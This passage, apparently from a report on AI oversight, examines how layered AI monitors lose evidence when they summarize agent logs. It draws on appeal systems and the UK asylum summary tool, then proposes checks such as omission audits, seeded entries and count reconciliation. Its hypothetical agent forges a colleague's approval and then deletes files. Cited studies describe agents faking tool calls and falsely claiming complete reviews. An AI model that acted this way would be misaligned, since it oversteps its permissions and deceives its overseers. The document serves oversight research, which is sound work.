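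To measure lost evidence, fresh reviewers also need to record more than whether they would change the verdict. In the storage example, the colleague may really have approved the deletion. If so, "no concern" was the right verdict even though the summary omitted entry 347, and a count of changed verdicts would miss the omission. The omission still matters because the same summarizer might leave out a similar entry when the claimed approval is false.

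Appeal figures are much more informative when cases are randomly assigned to different treatments, as in Ho and colleagues' study of the Board. Veterans chose which decisions to appeal in both the reviewed and the unreviewed group, so selection could not easily distort the comparison.

A fresh review that only rereads the file will repeat one of the mistakes that PIP tribunals correct. If a log contains no reliable evidence of whether the colleague approved the deletion, rereading all 400 entries won't settle the question. The reviewer has to message her and ask.

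## Whether citing the record keeps evidence in view

Fresh review is thorough but takes a lot of work, because someone has to reread the whole record. Record citations are a safeguard that takes less work. Each one points from a statement in a summary or decision to the exact place in the record that supports it, so a senior reviewer who doubts one line can check the cited entry without reading the rest.

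If each line of the 20-line summary in the storage example cites one log entry, a reviewer can check the whole summary by reading 20 entries, or 5% of the log. Without citations, she would have to search all 400 entries for the source of each line.

Citations also counteract some of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. If a summary line reads "colleague approved the deletion" and cites entry 212, anyone who opens the entry will find only the agent's own claim that the colleague approved it. Anthropic's usage summaries cite representative interactions so that a person can check them in this way.

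All of this helps with statements in the summary. Whether a citation rule also protects evidence the summarizer might leave out depends on what the rule requires people to cite.

### Rules that start from the text and rules that start from the record

Rule 28 of the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires each side's brief to cite the parts of the record it relies on. The rule doesn't require a party to cite documents that hurt its case. The court can leave that to the opponent, who has the same record and a strong reason to point out what the first brief omitted. Layered review usually has no opponent, so a similar rule for AI summaries would be much less useful.

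Social Security Administration judges must explain how persuasive they found the medical opinions in a claimant's file, so a reviewer can list the opinions in the file and look for each one in the decision. A decision that ignores a doctor's opinion breaks the rule even if everything it says is true and properly cited.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals has a broader duty. Section 7104 of govinfo's *Title 38*, the part of the US Code on veterans' benefits, requires the Board to base its decisions on "the entire record" and give written reasons for its findings and conclusions. Those reasons must cover "all material issues of fact and law presented on the record", according to the full text on FindLaw. A judge who omits a material issue has therefore not given adequate reasons, even if she supports the rest of the decision well.

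This wording covers omissions, but someone still has to decide which issues are material (important enough to affect the outcome). A summarizer has to make the same judgment when it chooses 20 lines from 400 entries.

### What remands say about the duty to explain

GAO found that about three-quarters of the veterans' court's reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanation, based on the Board's own records for fiscal years 2019 and 2021 and half of 2022. Board staff used their judgment to categorize each remand, so the exact share is uncertain. But the court also named inadequate reasons when Congress asked it to report on recurring problems.

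The Board blames a subjective standard for how common inadequate explanations are in the figures, but there is a less contentious reason. A court can see from the decision that an explanation is missing, but not whether the judge read a doctor's letter carefully. So wherever the law requires reasons, many of the faults a higher body finds will be in those reasons.

The high share therefore doesn't show that the duty has failed, and may even show that it exposes omissions. It is harder to tell whether having to explain a decision improves it. Judges could respond by reading more carefully, or by adding a stock paragraph that says they considered all the evidence. Remand figures can't distinguish these responses, because a decision with convincing boilerplate may never be remanded.

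Comments made to GAO suggest that the duty affects judges unevenly, even though they all work under the same statute. Two experts said that some Board judges write closely reasoned decisions that are difficult to appeal, while others do not. An official at a veterans' organization said that certain judges fail to consider evidence in the record. These comments are opinions rather than measurements of the judges' work.

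Social Security's experience is also ambiguous. The courts' complaints shifted towards support and consistency after the agency changed what judges had to explain for claims filed from March 2017. Courts can enforce only the rules that apply to a case, so the complaints would have changed anyway, though judges may also struggle with whatever explanation the rules require. A proper test would compare similar cases decided with and without a duty to explain, and the remand figures contain no such comparison.

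### Asylum summaries with no references

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, has tried giving decision-makers AI summaries without citations. Its tool summarizes the transcript of a claimant's asylum interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

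The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024 at two offices. In the first period, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The staff recorded their own times, and the Home Office picked the offices because they were available, so the saving could differ elsewhere.

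The missing references may have reduced the time saved. Some users said in interviews that the summary saved them little time because it didn't cite its sources. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

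Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, but this comparison leaves out the cases with the worst summaries. Because the pilot tested AI summaries together with a full human check, it offers little evidence about the summaries alone.

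The Home Office's quality checks, which it recorded in a system called Calibre, were also weak. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covers June to December 2025 and describes how senior caseworkers reviewed the work of the technical specialists who check quality. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of these reviews of checks on decisions were satisfactory, up from the previous year, when the pilot took place. Separately, a central team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 did not have enough evidence to support a decision. These figures cover more offices than the pilot did, but they make the claim of "similar quality" much less reassuring.

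### After the pilot

The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring it continuously and evaluating it again afterward. The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted with a claim. However, a check on whole documents may not reveal that someone overlooked one answer in a 50-page transcript.

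In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against its source. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool. The objection is compatible with the minister's answer, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, makes the stronger claim that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the record. This goes a little too far, because an overview can also make a long transcript quicker to read, and some users described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office didn't separate time saved by faster reading from time saved by skipping pages.

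Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment, and 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second stage failed there, or about 15% of the original sample. Both percentages are higher than the pilot's 9%, though the specialists may have applied a different standard.

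Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticizes the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That share depends on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, which seems high because only about 58,500 people were waiting for a first decision in October 2025. Even if the share is that small, the 203 summaries checked are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, provided the Home Office chose them at random. The more serious problem is that faulty summaries outside the sample stayed in use.

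Caseworkers weren't finding many of the faults in the summaries. Illingworth reports that the complaints inbox received seven messages in four months. People often don't bother to report faults, but a reader with no references and little time would also have trouble noticing them.

The marking system is weakest on omissions. According to a Home Office reply to an information request, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist might still call a summary with an obvious gap unhelpful, but a clear, consistent summary that omits the decisive part of a claimant's story could pass.

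Claimants can correct the interview record, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the tool or show them the summary, so they have no chance to notice what it leaves out. Adding references would help caseworkers check the summary, but claimants still wouldn't see it.

### A graph that keeps the original evidence

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building citations into the material that an AI monitor reads. Its graph organizes evidence about an agent's work and links every item to its source. A program divides the material into pieces, each with an identifier, its original text and its location. For an agent's log, the program groups these pieces into behaviors, each consisting of the user's request, the agent's actions and its response. It then groups behaviors that belong to the same task and links related groups.

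No language model helps build the graph, so no summarizer can change "may" to "is". The monitor reads the original text in a more useful order. It can still miss evidence, because for large software projects it first selects which files to inspect, and the program shows it only the connected parts.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on the AgentMonBench benchmark. In one part, SilentSwap, they took 100 software projects with detailed written requirements and made five small changes to each. Every change broke a documented requirement but still passed the project's existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor had to find the altered code and explain how its behavior had changed.

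Another part, FeedbackTrace, used 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor received each session up to that objection. It had to identify the decision the agent should have asked the user about and cite the evidence for it.

The table compares monitors that read the material directly with monitors that used the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are averages across the eight models.

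| What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol, graph | All models, direct | All models, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the altered code | 0.464 | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.558 |
| Understanding the change | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.413 | 0.439 |
| Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.421 | 0.469 |
| Citing at least one of the right pieces of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.564 |
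| Citing enough evidence to establish the decision | 0.533 | 0.585 | 0.487 | 0.545 |

The graph helped every model locate altered code but helped them much less with understanding it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the location score rose by 0.207 and the understanding score didn't change. A monitor can evidently find the right lines and still misjudge what they do.

However, the scoring may hide some improvement. A monitor got no credit for understanding unless it fully explained at least four of the five changes, so one that went from explaining one change to explaining three would still score zero. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and better monitors are now available.

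A graph alone didn't produce the benefit. An adapted version of RepoGraph, an existing tool that links pieces of code but doesn't match them to the written requirements, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a location score of 0.459, slightly below its score with direct reading. Matching evidence to what the user asked for may be an important part of the design.

Longer logs made it harder for monitors to cite the right evidence. For three of the models, monitors cited at least one right piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but only 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the 42% to 53%, which is a useful gain, but these monitors still missed the key evidence in almost half of the longest sessions.

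This scoring is stricter than an ordinary citation check. Sun and colleagues knew where the altered code was, so a monitor lost marks for every change it didn't report. In real oversight, nobody has a list of the changes, so a checker can test only the citations the monitor supplies.

The benchmark's construction gives a rougher indication of how reliable model citations are. For FeedbackTrace, a model saw the user's objection, drafted a description of the agent's decision and cited one or two pieces of evidence. Human reviewers kept the cited evidence unchanged in 64 of 100 sessions. In another part of the benchmark, models had to find the code that carried out a known requirement, and reviewers adopted a model's answer for 322 of 484 requirements, or 67%. The other answers weren't necessarily wrong. FeedbackTrace reviewers wanted the smallest sufficient set of evidence, so they may have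 removed correct but unnecessary citations. Still, reviewers changed about a third of the answers even though the models had been told what to look for.

Sun and colleagues also used the graph to review five research tasks carried out by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, a check of an outside service appeared to pass, but the program had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex hadn't disclosed the problem without the graph-based review, but with it told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. Five chosen cases can't establish how often this would work, but they include a missing verification of the kind that summaries often omit.

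### Five correct citations and a wrong verdict

Suppose that in the storage example the colleague never approved anything, and the agent wrote the note about her approval itself when it edited its task file in entry 58. A reviewer summarizes the log in five lines, each with a citation, and leaves out both that edit and the admission in entry 347:

| Line in the summary | Cited entry | What the entry contains |
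|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to clear old files | 1 | The user's request |
| The agent listed the files and their dates | 40 | The list |
| The agent reported that a colleague had approved deleting one folder | 212 | The agent's report |
| The agent deleted the folder | 213 | The command and its result |
| The agent finished the task without errors | 400 | The final status message |

The reviewer concludes that the deletion was authorized and marks the run "no concern". The verdict is wrong, even though every line is true and every citation is correct.

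Two simple measures show what a citation check misses:

citation accuracy = statements that their citations support / all cited statements

coverage = decisive entries that the summary includes / all decisive entries in the record

All five citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 100%. The decisive entries are 58, 212 and 347, and the summary includes only one of them, so coverage is 33%. A checker can calculate accuracy by opening the five cited entries, but has to know what else is in the log to calculate coverage.

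The citations could still help a careful reviewer notice that the verdict treats the deletion as authorized while entry 212 contains only the agent's claim. The reviewer could then ask for the colleague's message, and searching the log for her name might turn up entry 347. But the reviewer would have to become suspicious first, and in Hu's experiment, naming the source of a claim did not make every monitor cautious.

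A strict citation rule could encourage some omissions. The finding that an agent never contacted a colleague may be important, but no single log entry proves it. The reviewer would have to search the whole log and report that it found no message. If a company penalizes its models for uncited statements, they may learn to leave such findings out. The rule would need to let a reviewer cite a search by stating what it looked for and which entries it covered.

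When reviewers summarize other summaries, the citations in every layer need to point to the original log entries, because a checker who follows a citation only to the summary below never reaches the log. Even then, if each line cites only one entry, cutting a summary from 20 lines to 3 removes 17 of the 20 links.

A stricter rule, modeled on Social Security's, could require the summarizer to account for every log entry that mentions permission or approval, just as a judge must account for the medical opinions in a file. That would bring entries 212 and 347 together in the summary and expose the unverified approval. The rule might still miss entry 58, which records only that the agent edited its task file.

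## Checks for a layered AI oversight scheme

A company that runs layered review can find out what its summaries leave out before an appeal or accident reveals it. The nine checks below are a proposal, not an established standard. Several adapt published methods, but nobody appears to have tested the whole set together. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a named study reports them.

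| Proposed check | Loss it targets | Main cost | Tried in AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write every summary from the record, and keep the record | Facts that disappear in repeated summarizing | Rereading and storage | Not with reviewers; Liu tested it with agents playing games |
| 2. Attach source and verification status to each claim | Doubts that separate from the claims they qualify | A few dozen tokens per claim | Partly; Hu tested an added warning |
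| 3. Audit omissions as well as citations | Facts that a summary leaves out | Cents per summary, plus people to confirm the results | Apparently not; tested on hospital summaries |
| 4. Give one reader the record and a single task | Omissions in an important case | One full reading of the record | Apparently not; tested on medical notes |
| 5. Decide a random sample afresh | Wrong verdicts that nobody contests | A full review of each sampled case | Apparently not; public bodies sample decisions |
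| 6. Plant seeded entries | Facts lost at a particular layer | Building realistic test logs | Partly; companies plant synthetic attacks |
| 7. Reconcile counts | Material that nobody received or opened | Very little | Partly; tested on agents reviewing files |
| 8. Send doubtful cases up with the record attached | Warnings that arrive without their evidence | Time at the top layer | Partly; Anthropic's misuse reviewers open original prompts |
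| 9. Separate measurement from the team under review | Errors hidden by lenient scoring | Independent staff | Partly, through outside evaluators such as METR |

### 1. Write every summary from the record, and keep the record

Each reviewer should write from the original log and use the summary from the layer below only as a guide to it. The best evidence for this is Liu's finding that notes written from the full record recovered most of what repeated summarizing had lost.

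Rereading every log at every layer would use a lot of tokens. Suppose the first layer reads 1,000 logs of 30,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens. If two higher layers reread every log, the total rises to 90 million. But if the first layer escalates only 5% of the logs, having both higher layers reread those adds just 3 million tokens. This protects only the escalated cases, so the company needs other checks on the 95% that the first reviewer closes.

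Software outside the agent's control has to keep the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite a METR investigation of agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that keeps an unchanged copy of a coding agent's transcript. A model uses this copy to build a map that links the agent's final claims to the actions, files and tests behind them. The map is only the model's interpretation, so every part of it links back to the original transcript. The tool also lists any parts of the transcript it couldn't recognize instead of silently dropping them. The paper illustrates the tool with two sessions, which show how a reviewer could use it but not whether reviewers find more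 errors with it.

### 2. Attach source and verification status to each claim

Every claim in a summary should have two fixed fields that record who made it and who, if anyone, verified it. The verification field would start as "unverified" and change only when a reviewer cites the log entry that contains the verification. A program would copy both fields from layer to layer, so a summarizer could still drop a claim but couldn't keep it without its verification status.

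Designs for such fields already exist. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) includes working code for messages marked as either unverified or verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) adds a confidence grade and an instruction to treat the claim as a hypothesis.

If one layer drops a claim's status, later layers can't reliably reconstruct it, because very different states of uncertainty can produce the same written message, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

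Hu recommends attaching verification status to authorization claims as structured data, but tested only a weaker repair, adding an "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost their warning. The tag reduced approval of risky actions by 15 to 27 percentage points, though approval stayed well above its level with the original warning. The test used only 15 notes per monitor, but it suggests that a visible label isn't enough. The proposal therefore adds a rule that a program can enforce, which is that no reviewer may close a case as "no concern" if the verdict depends on an unverified claim.

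The evidence is better for keeping important facts outside the summary. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), software stored ten facts for a coding agent and put them back whenever compaction cleared the agent's context. It restored all ten after each of 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens each time. Details that nobody had stored were still lost.

### 3. Audit omissions as well as citations

An omission audit checks whether the summary leaves out anything important from the record. Most of a long log doesn't belong in a summary, so the auditor needs some way to judge which entries matter.

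*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) handles these two judgments separately for summaries of hospital stays. The system first scores each sentence in the patient's notes for salience, meaning how likely a clinician is to include its content in a summary. It learned this from 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had already summarized. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and the system reports the uncovered ones as possible omissions.

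Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of asking a language model to score every sentence. Two doctors then reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries:

| | Salience learned from clinicians | Salience judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
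| Confirmed by both doctors | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |

The study doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because the doctors didn't read every record in full. They also saw no control sentences that the summary already covered, so the study doesn't show how readily they would have wrongly confirmed an omission.

AI companies don't have decades of expert summaries of agent logs to learn from. They could start with incidents that investigators have explained, and treat the log entries the investigators relied on as examples of what matters. A system trained on these examples would probably be weakest on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

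*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system that searches for omissions in a different way. The system broke 152 documents on industrial policy into about 17,750 short claims, sorted the claims into themes and summarized each theme. A model then compared each summary with the claims assigned to it to find any that were missing, called "orphans", and the system rewrote the summary to include them. The run took about 14 hours and cost about $300.

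The number of orphans rose from 14,008 in the first round to 15,657 in the fifth. The detector was deliberately strict, and the summaries were written from scratch each round, so these numbers don't measure how much was missing from the final text. Morrissey reports no formal evaluation of that.

When Morrissey asked the model to split overloaded themes, it sometimes left them unchanged and reported that it had fixed them. The model also lost about a third of the citations as it rewrote the text. Asking it to put them back mostly failed, but having it write small edits for a program to insert worked better. A company should therefore run the audit again after every repair, even if the summarizer reports success.

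An automatic signal that takes less work doesn't yet look good enough. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the source and measure how much this changes the probability a model assigns to the same summary. The probability should change more if the summary covers the fact. The method distinguished covered from omitted facts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but this fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 after they adjusted for harmless rewording.

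### 4. Give one reader the record and a single task

For an important case, one reader should get the full log and only list what the summary leaves out, without judging the agent, improving the prose or checking citations.

Asking a reviewer whether anything is missing works badly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single error. Across eight ways of asking a model to score the notes, it ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Voting and different wording didn't produce a usable detector for omissions.

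Splitting the task into steps helped. The model first listed the facts that the consultation established, then checked whether the note contained each one. The more careful version, with a separate check for every fact, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt that asked for the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

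Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries have a serious omission. At these rates, the single prompt would find 37 of them and wrongly flag 56 other summaries, while the careful version would find 25 and wrongly flag 24. Either would save a person a lot of reading, but a summary that wasn't flagged could still have a serious omission. Both also tended to miss an omission when the note mentioned the omitted fact more than once.

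The proposed reader should therefore list the relevant facts before opening the summary, using a written definition of "relevant". When two models graded the importance of the same medical details without a written definition, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement was much higher in a later comparison that used a written standard, but that comparison also used a different pair of models.

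### 5. Decide a random sample afresh

The top layer should regularly review a random sample of cases from scratch. The company should draw the sample after the lower layers have finished, so those layers can't take extra care with the chosen cases.

Suppose the top layer reviews 300 random runs and changes no verdicts. If it would change a share *p* of all verdicts, the chance of finding none in the sample is:

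(1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean reviews gives approximately the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean reviews.

An error rate of 1% could still mean 1,000 wrong verdicts among 100,000 runs. If ten of the 100,000 runs contain a severe breach, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them.

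A separate sample of risky runs is much more likely to include a breach. Suppose 2,000 of the runs involve deletions, permissions or passwords, and these include eight of the ten breaches. Reviewing 300 of the 2,000 gives a 73% chance of seeing at least one breach. The company still needs the general sample because the other two breaches are outside this group.

The two samples need different weights in any overall figure. If reviewers change six verdicts among 300 risky runs and one among 300 others, pooling the samples gives an error rate of 1.2%. But the risky group contains only 2% of all runs, so weighting each sample by its group's share of runs gives an estimate of about 0.37%.

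The Administrative Conference of the United States gives similar advice to public bodies in Recommendation 2021-10, for which Ho and colleagues wrote the supporting report. The recommendation suggests combining methods, because reviewers using random sampling can spend a lot of time on cases with nothing wrong, and targeted selection can miss problems nobody expected. It also warns against relying only on appealed cases.

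### 6. Plant seeded entries

A company can find where evidence disappears by adding an invented fact to a copy of a real log and sending the copy through every layer. A checker then looks for the fact in each summary, however it is worded. Using a copy keeps the invented fact out of the real files.

A fact planted as a test has to matter to the verdict, and a reader has to be able to find it. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in collections of files, they recorded every line needed to identify each defect, then confirmed that a model could find it when given only the relevant files. They also confirmed that the model stopped reporting the defect after they removed it.

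Suppose a company sends 200 seeded entries through three layers:

| Layer | Entries received | Entries passed on | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Second | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |
| Third | 150 | 140 | 0.93 |
| All three | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The second layer accounts for half of the 60 losses, so it is the one to repair first. If it kept everything, overall retention would rise from 70% to 84%. Perfecting the first layer would raise it only to 78%, and perfecting the third to 75%. But the difference between the first two layers is close to what chance could produce with this many entries, so the company should run another batch before starting an expensive redesign.

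The company should also report each kind of evidence separately. If 132 of 150 entries about actions reached the top (88%) but only 8 of 50 admissions of doubt did (16%), overall retention would still be 70%.

Companies' tests with synthetic attacks cover part of what a layered scheme needs to check. GovAI wants companies to report the share of attacks that reach a person, how long detection takes, and the share of agent output that the monitors cover. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

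A reviewer's own report of what its summary kept is no substitute for checking the summary. In a pilot for *Delivery, Not Storage*, the model wrote in its summary that it had kept all ten seeded facts, but the summary contained none of them.

### 7. Reconcile counts

At every layer, a program should compare how many items reviewers received, opened and covered. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs, the first layer receives 970, reviewers open 940, and 935 end up either in a summary or on a list of items set aside for a stated reason. The company then has to explain gaps of 30, 30 and 5 runs.

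The total number of runs has to come from outside the review software, such as from the system that starts the agents, so that it includes runs the software never received. Comparing that total with the number of runs the software received might have revealed the transcripts that Anthropic's first search for internet incidents missed.

Smyth and colleagues provide strong evidence that a reviewer's final report can't replace this count. They asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough to fit in the models' context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file completely unread. A file counted as read if the model read even one line that appeared only in that file.

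In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. More reviews were complete when agents were required to use helper agents, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model.

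The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the percentages may be lower in ordinary work. Even so, counting the files an agent opens takes almost no extra work, because the software already records them. The count should cover individual log entries where possible, because in 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

Counting can't show whether a reviewer understood an entry. Even when agents had read all the evidence for a planted defect, they failed to report it about 17% of the time.

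### 8. Send doubtful cases up with the record attached

Any reviewer who has doubts about a case should be able to pass it to the next layer with the full log, without having to resolve them first. The escalation stage in Rahman's experiment had no access to the original evidence, and it recovered none of the damaged cases.

The main drawback is the extra work for top-level reviewers. If lower reviewers send up 2% of 5,000 runs, someone has to review 100 logs. A company can limit how many it reviews, but it should list the cases still waiting so that the limit doesn't cause more warnings to be lost.

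Whenever a higher layer changes a verdict, it should record the old verdict, the new one and the log entry that led to the change. If 14 of 20 changes involve an approval that lost its status at the second layer, the company knows what to repair. Under Recommendation 2021-10, agencies should similarly record who evaluated the evidence, who drafted the decision and how the decision dealt with each issue.

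Somebody also has to act on these reasons. Ho and colleagues report that by the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had learned that the reasons for remands stayed largely the same and that remands hadn't significantly changed how its judges decided cases. A company should test each repair with new seeded entries to see whether the same loss continues.

### 9. Separate measurement from the team under review

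The team that runs the reviewers shouldn't choose the audit sample, write the scoring rules or calculate the accuracy rate. An organization that benefits from finding few errors can report high accuracy, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

Recommendation 2021-10 says quality staff should have enough time and expertise, and should be free from pressure by the people whose work they review, including threats to their jobs. It also says agencies should publish their quality standards and periodically check whether the quality system achieves its goals. An AI company could assign quality reviews to a separate internal team or an outside evaluator.

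Whoever controls the scoring instructions can greatly change the results. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by commercial AI products, Fox, Markham and colleagues had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when strictly instructed to reject any accusation it could reasonably refute, and 79.0% under lenient instructions.

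A company could therefore greatly change its reported error rate without changing any summaries. The independent team should settle its instructions before it sees the results and publish them with the rate. The company also shouldn't train its AI reviewers directly on the audit scores, because the reviewers might learn to satisfy the audit without keeping more evidence. In a related rule for people, Recommendation 2021-10 warns agencies not to use quality findings in ways that improperly influence decisions or personnel matters.

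### Privacy, recognizable tests and shared blind spots

Keeping complete logs and opening more of them exposes more private information. This is a serious objection when the logs contain customers' conversations, and a smaller one when they record a company's internal agents. The company can limit who opens a log, record each access and set a deletion date. Nobody can decide a case again from the original evidence once its log is deleted, so the deletion date should fall after any likely appeal or investigation.

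Seeded entries can also test privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026) plants unique strings in conversations and counts it as a failure if they appear in published summaries of groups of conversations. A company could plant two kinds of entry in the same log, such as an unverified approval that should reach the top layer of review and a home telephone number that shouldn't.

Reviewers may recognize planted evidence and read more carefully, which would make retention look too high. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with neutral instructions and ordinary-looking tasks. A company can copy seeds from real incidents and ask another model to pick out the altered logs. If the model does much better than chance, the seeds are too obvious. Fresh reviews avoid this problem for the lower layers if the company chooses the sample after those layers have finished.

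Fresh reviewers who make the same mistakes as the original ones are a harder problem. If they notice only half of the wrong verdicts, 300 reviews without a change limit the true error rate to about 2%, not 1%. If they can't recognize a certain kind of misconduct at all, even a million clean reviews provide no evidence about it. Giving fresh reviewers some seeded logs would help estimate what they miss, at least for the kinds of evidence that someone thought to plant.

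Using reviewers from a different model family may help. In *One note in three*, one model family confirmed a failure in 27.8% of the sampled notes and another in 54.8%, under the same strict instructions. But adding the second family as a second opinion, with a third model to settle disagreements, raised the share of notes with a confirmed failure by only one percentage point. The way a company settles disagreements can therefore cancel the benefit of having different reviewers. Cases where the reviewers disagree are good ones to send to a person.

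People should also decide some of the cases on which all the models agree. People miss omissions too. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checking AI-written messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. But they caught other objective errors at about the same rate, so they didn't share the models' particular weakness with missing information.

### A minimum set for a small budget

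Rereading the log at every layer and auditing every summary for omissions may cost too much at first. A small team could start with this:

- Keep every log where agents and reviewers can't edit it.
- Have a program reconcile the runs that agents completed with those that reviewers received, opened and covered.
- Attach source and verification status to claims about permission or approval, and send a case up with its log if the verdict depends on an unverified claim.
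- Each month, have someone outside the review team decide 25 random runs afresh, then list what each summary lacked.
- Each month, send 20 seeded logs through all the layers.

At half an hour per log, the fresh reviews would take 12.5 hours a month. There would be 300 of these reviews after a year and 200 seeded entries after ten months. A company that changes its models or instructions during that time can't treat the results as one sample, because they come from different systems. One month's 20 seeded entries would still be enough to expose a very bad layer, such as one that drops half of them.

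Ho and colleagues note that agencies with few resources may find it easier to have existing staff review each other's work than to create a separate unit. Staff who review colleagues' work still have less time for their own cases. If more money is available, the first addition should probably be to have higher reviewers write from the log in every case that reaches them.

### The minimum set applied to 400 entries

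In the storage example, suppose again that the agent itself wrote the note in entry 58 about the colleague's approval. The first reviewer opens all 400 entries but leaves entries 58 and 347 out of the 20-line summary. The count of opened entries doesn't reveal this omission, because the reviewer opened both.

The summary lists the approval from entry 212 with the agent as its source and "unverified" as its status. Nobody can change the status, because the log contains no confirmation from the colleague. A program copies both fields into the 3-line summary. The verdict depends on the approval, so the program blocks "no concern" and sends the case and the log to the top reviewer. She searches for the colleague's name and finds entry 347, which leads her to the task file and the edit in entry 58. She then asks the colleague.

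This fails if the first reviewer also leaves out the approval and writes only that the agent cleared some old files, because the summary then has no approval claim to attach a status to. A program could search the log directly for deletions and require a verified approval for each one that needs permission, but it would first need a list of the actions that need permission.

Without such a rule, whether anyone reopens this run's log may depend on the monthly sample. If the company has 5,000 runs a month, a sample of 25 has a 0.5% chance of including this one. The seeded logs are more likely to reveal the weakness. If 20 of them contain a remark like the one in entry 347 and only nine of those remarks reach the 20-line summary, the company learns that its first reviewer often drops such remarks, even if nobody reopens this log.
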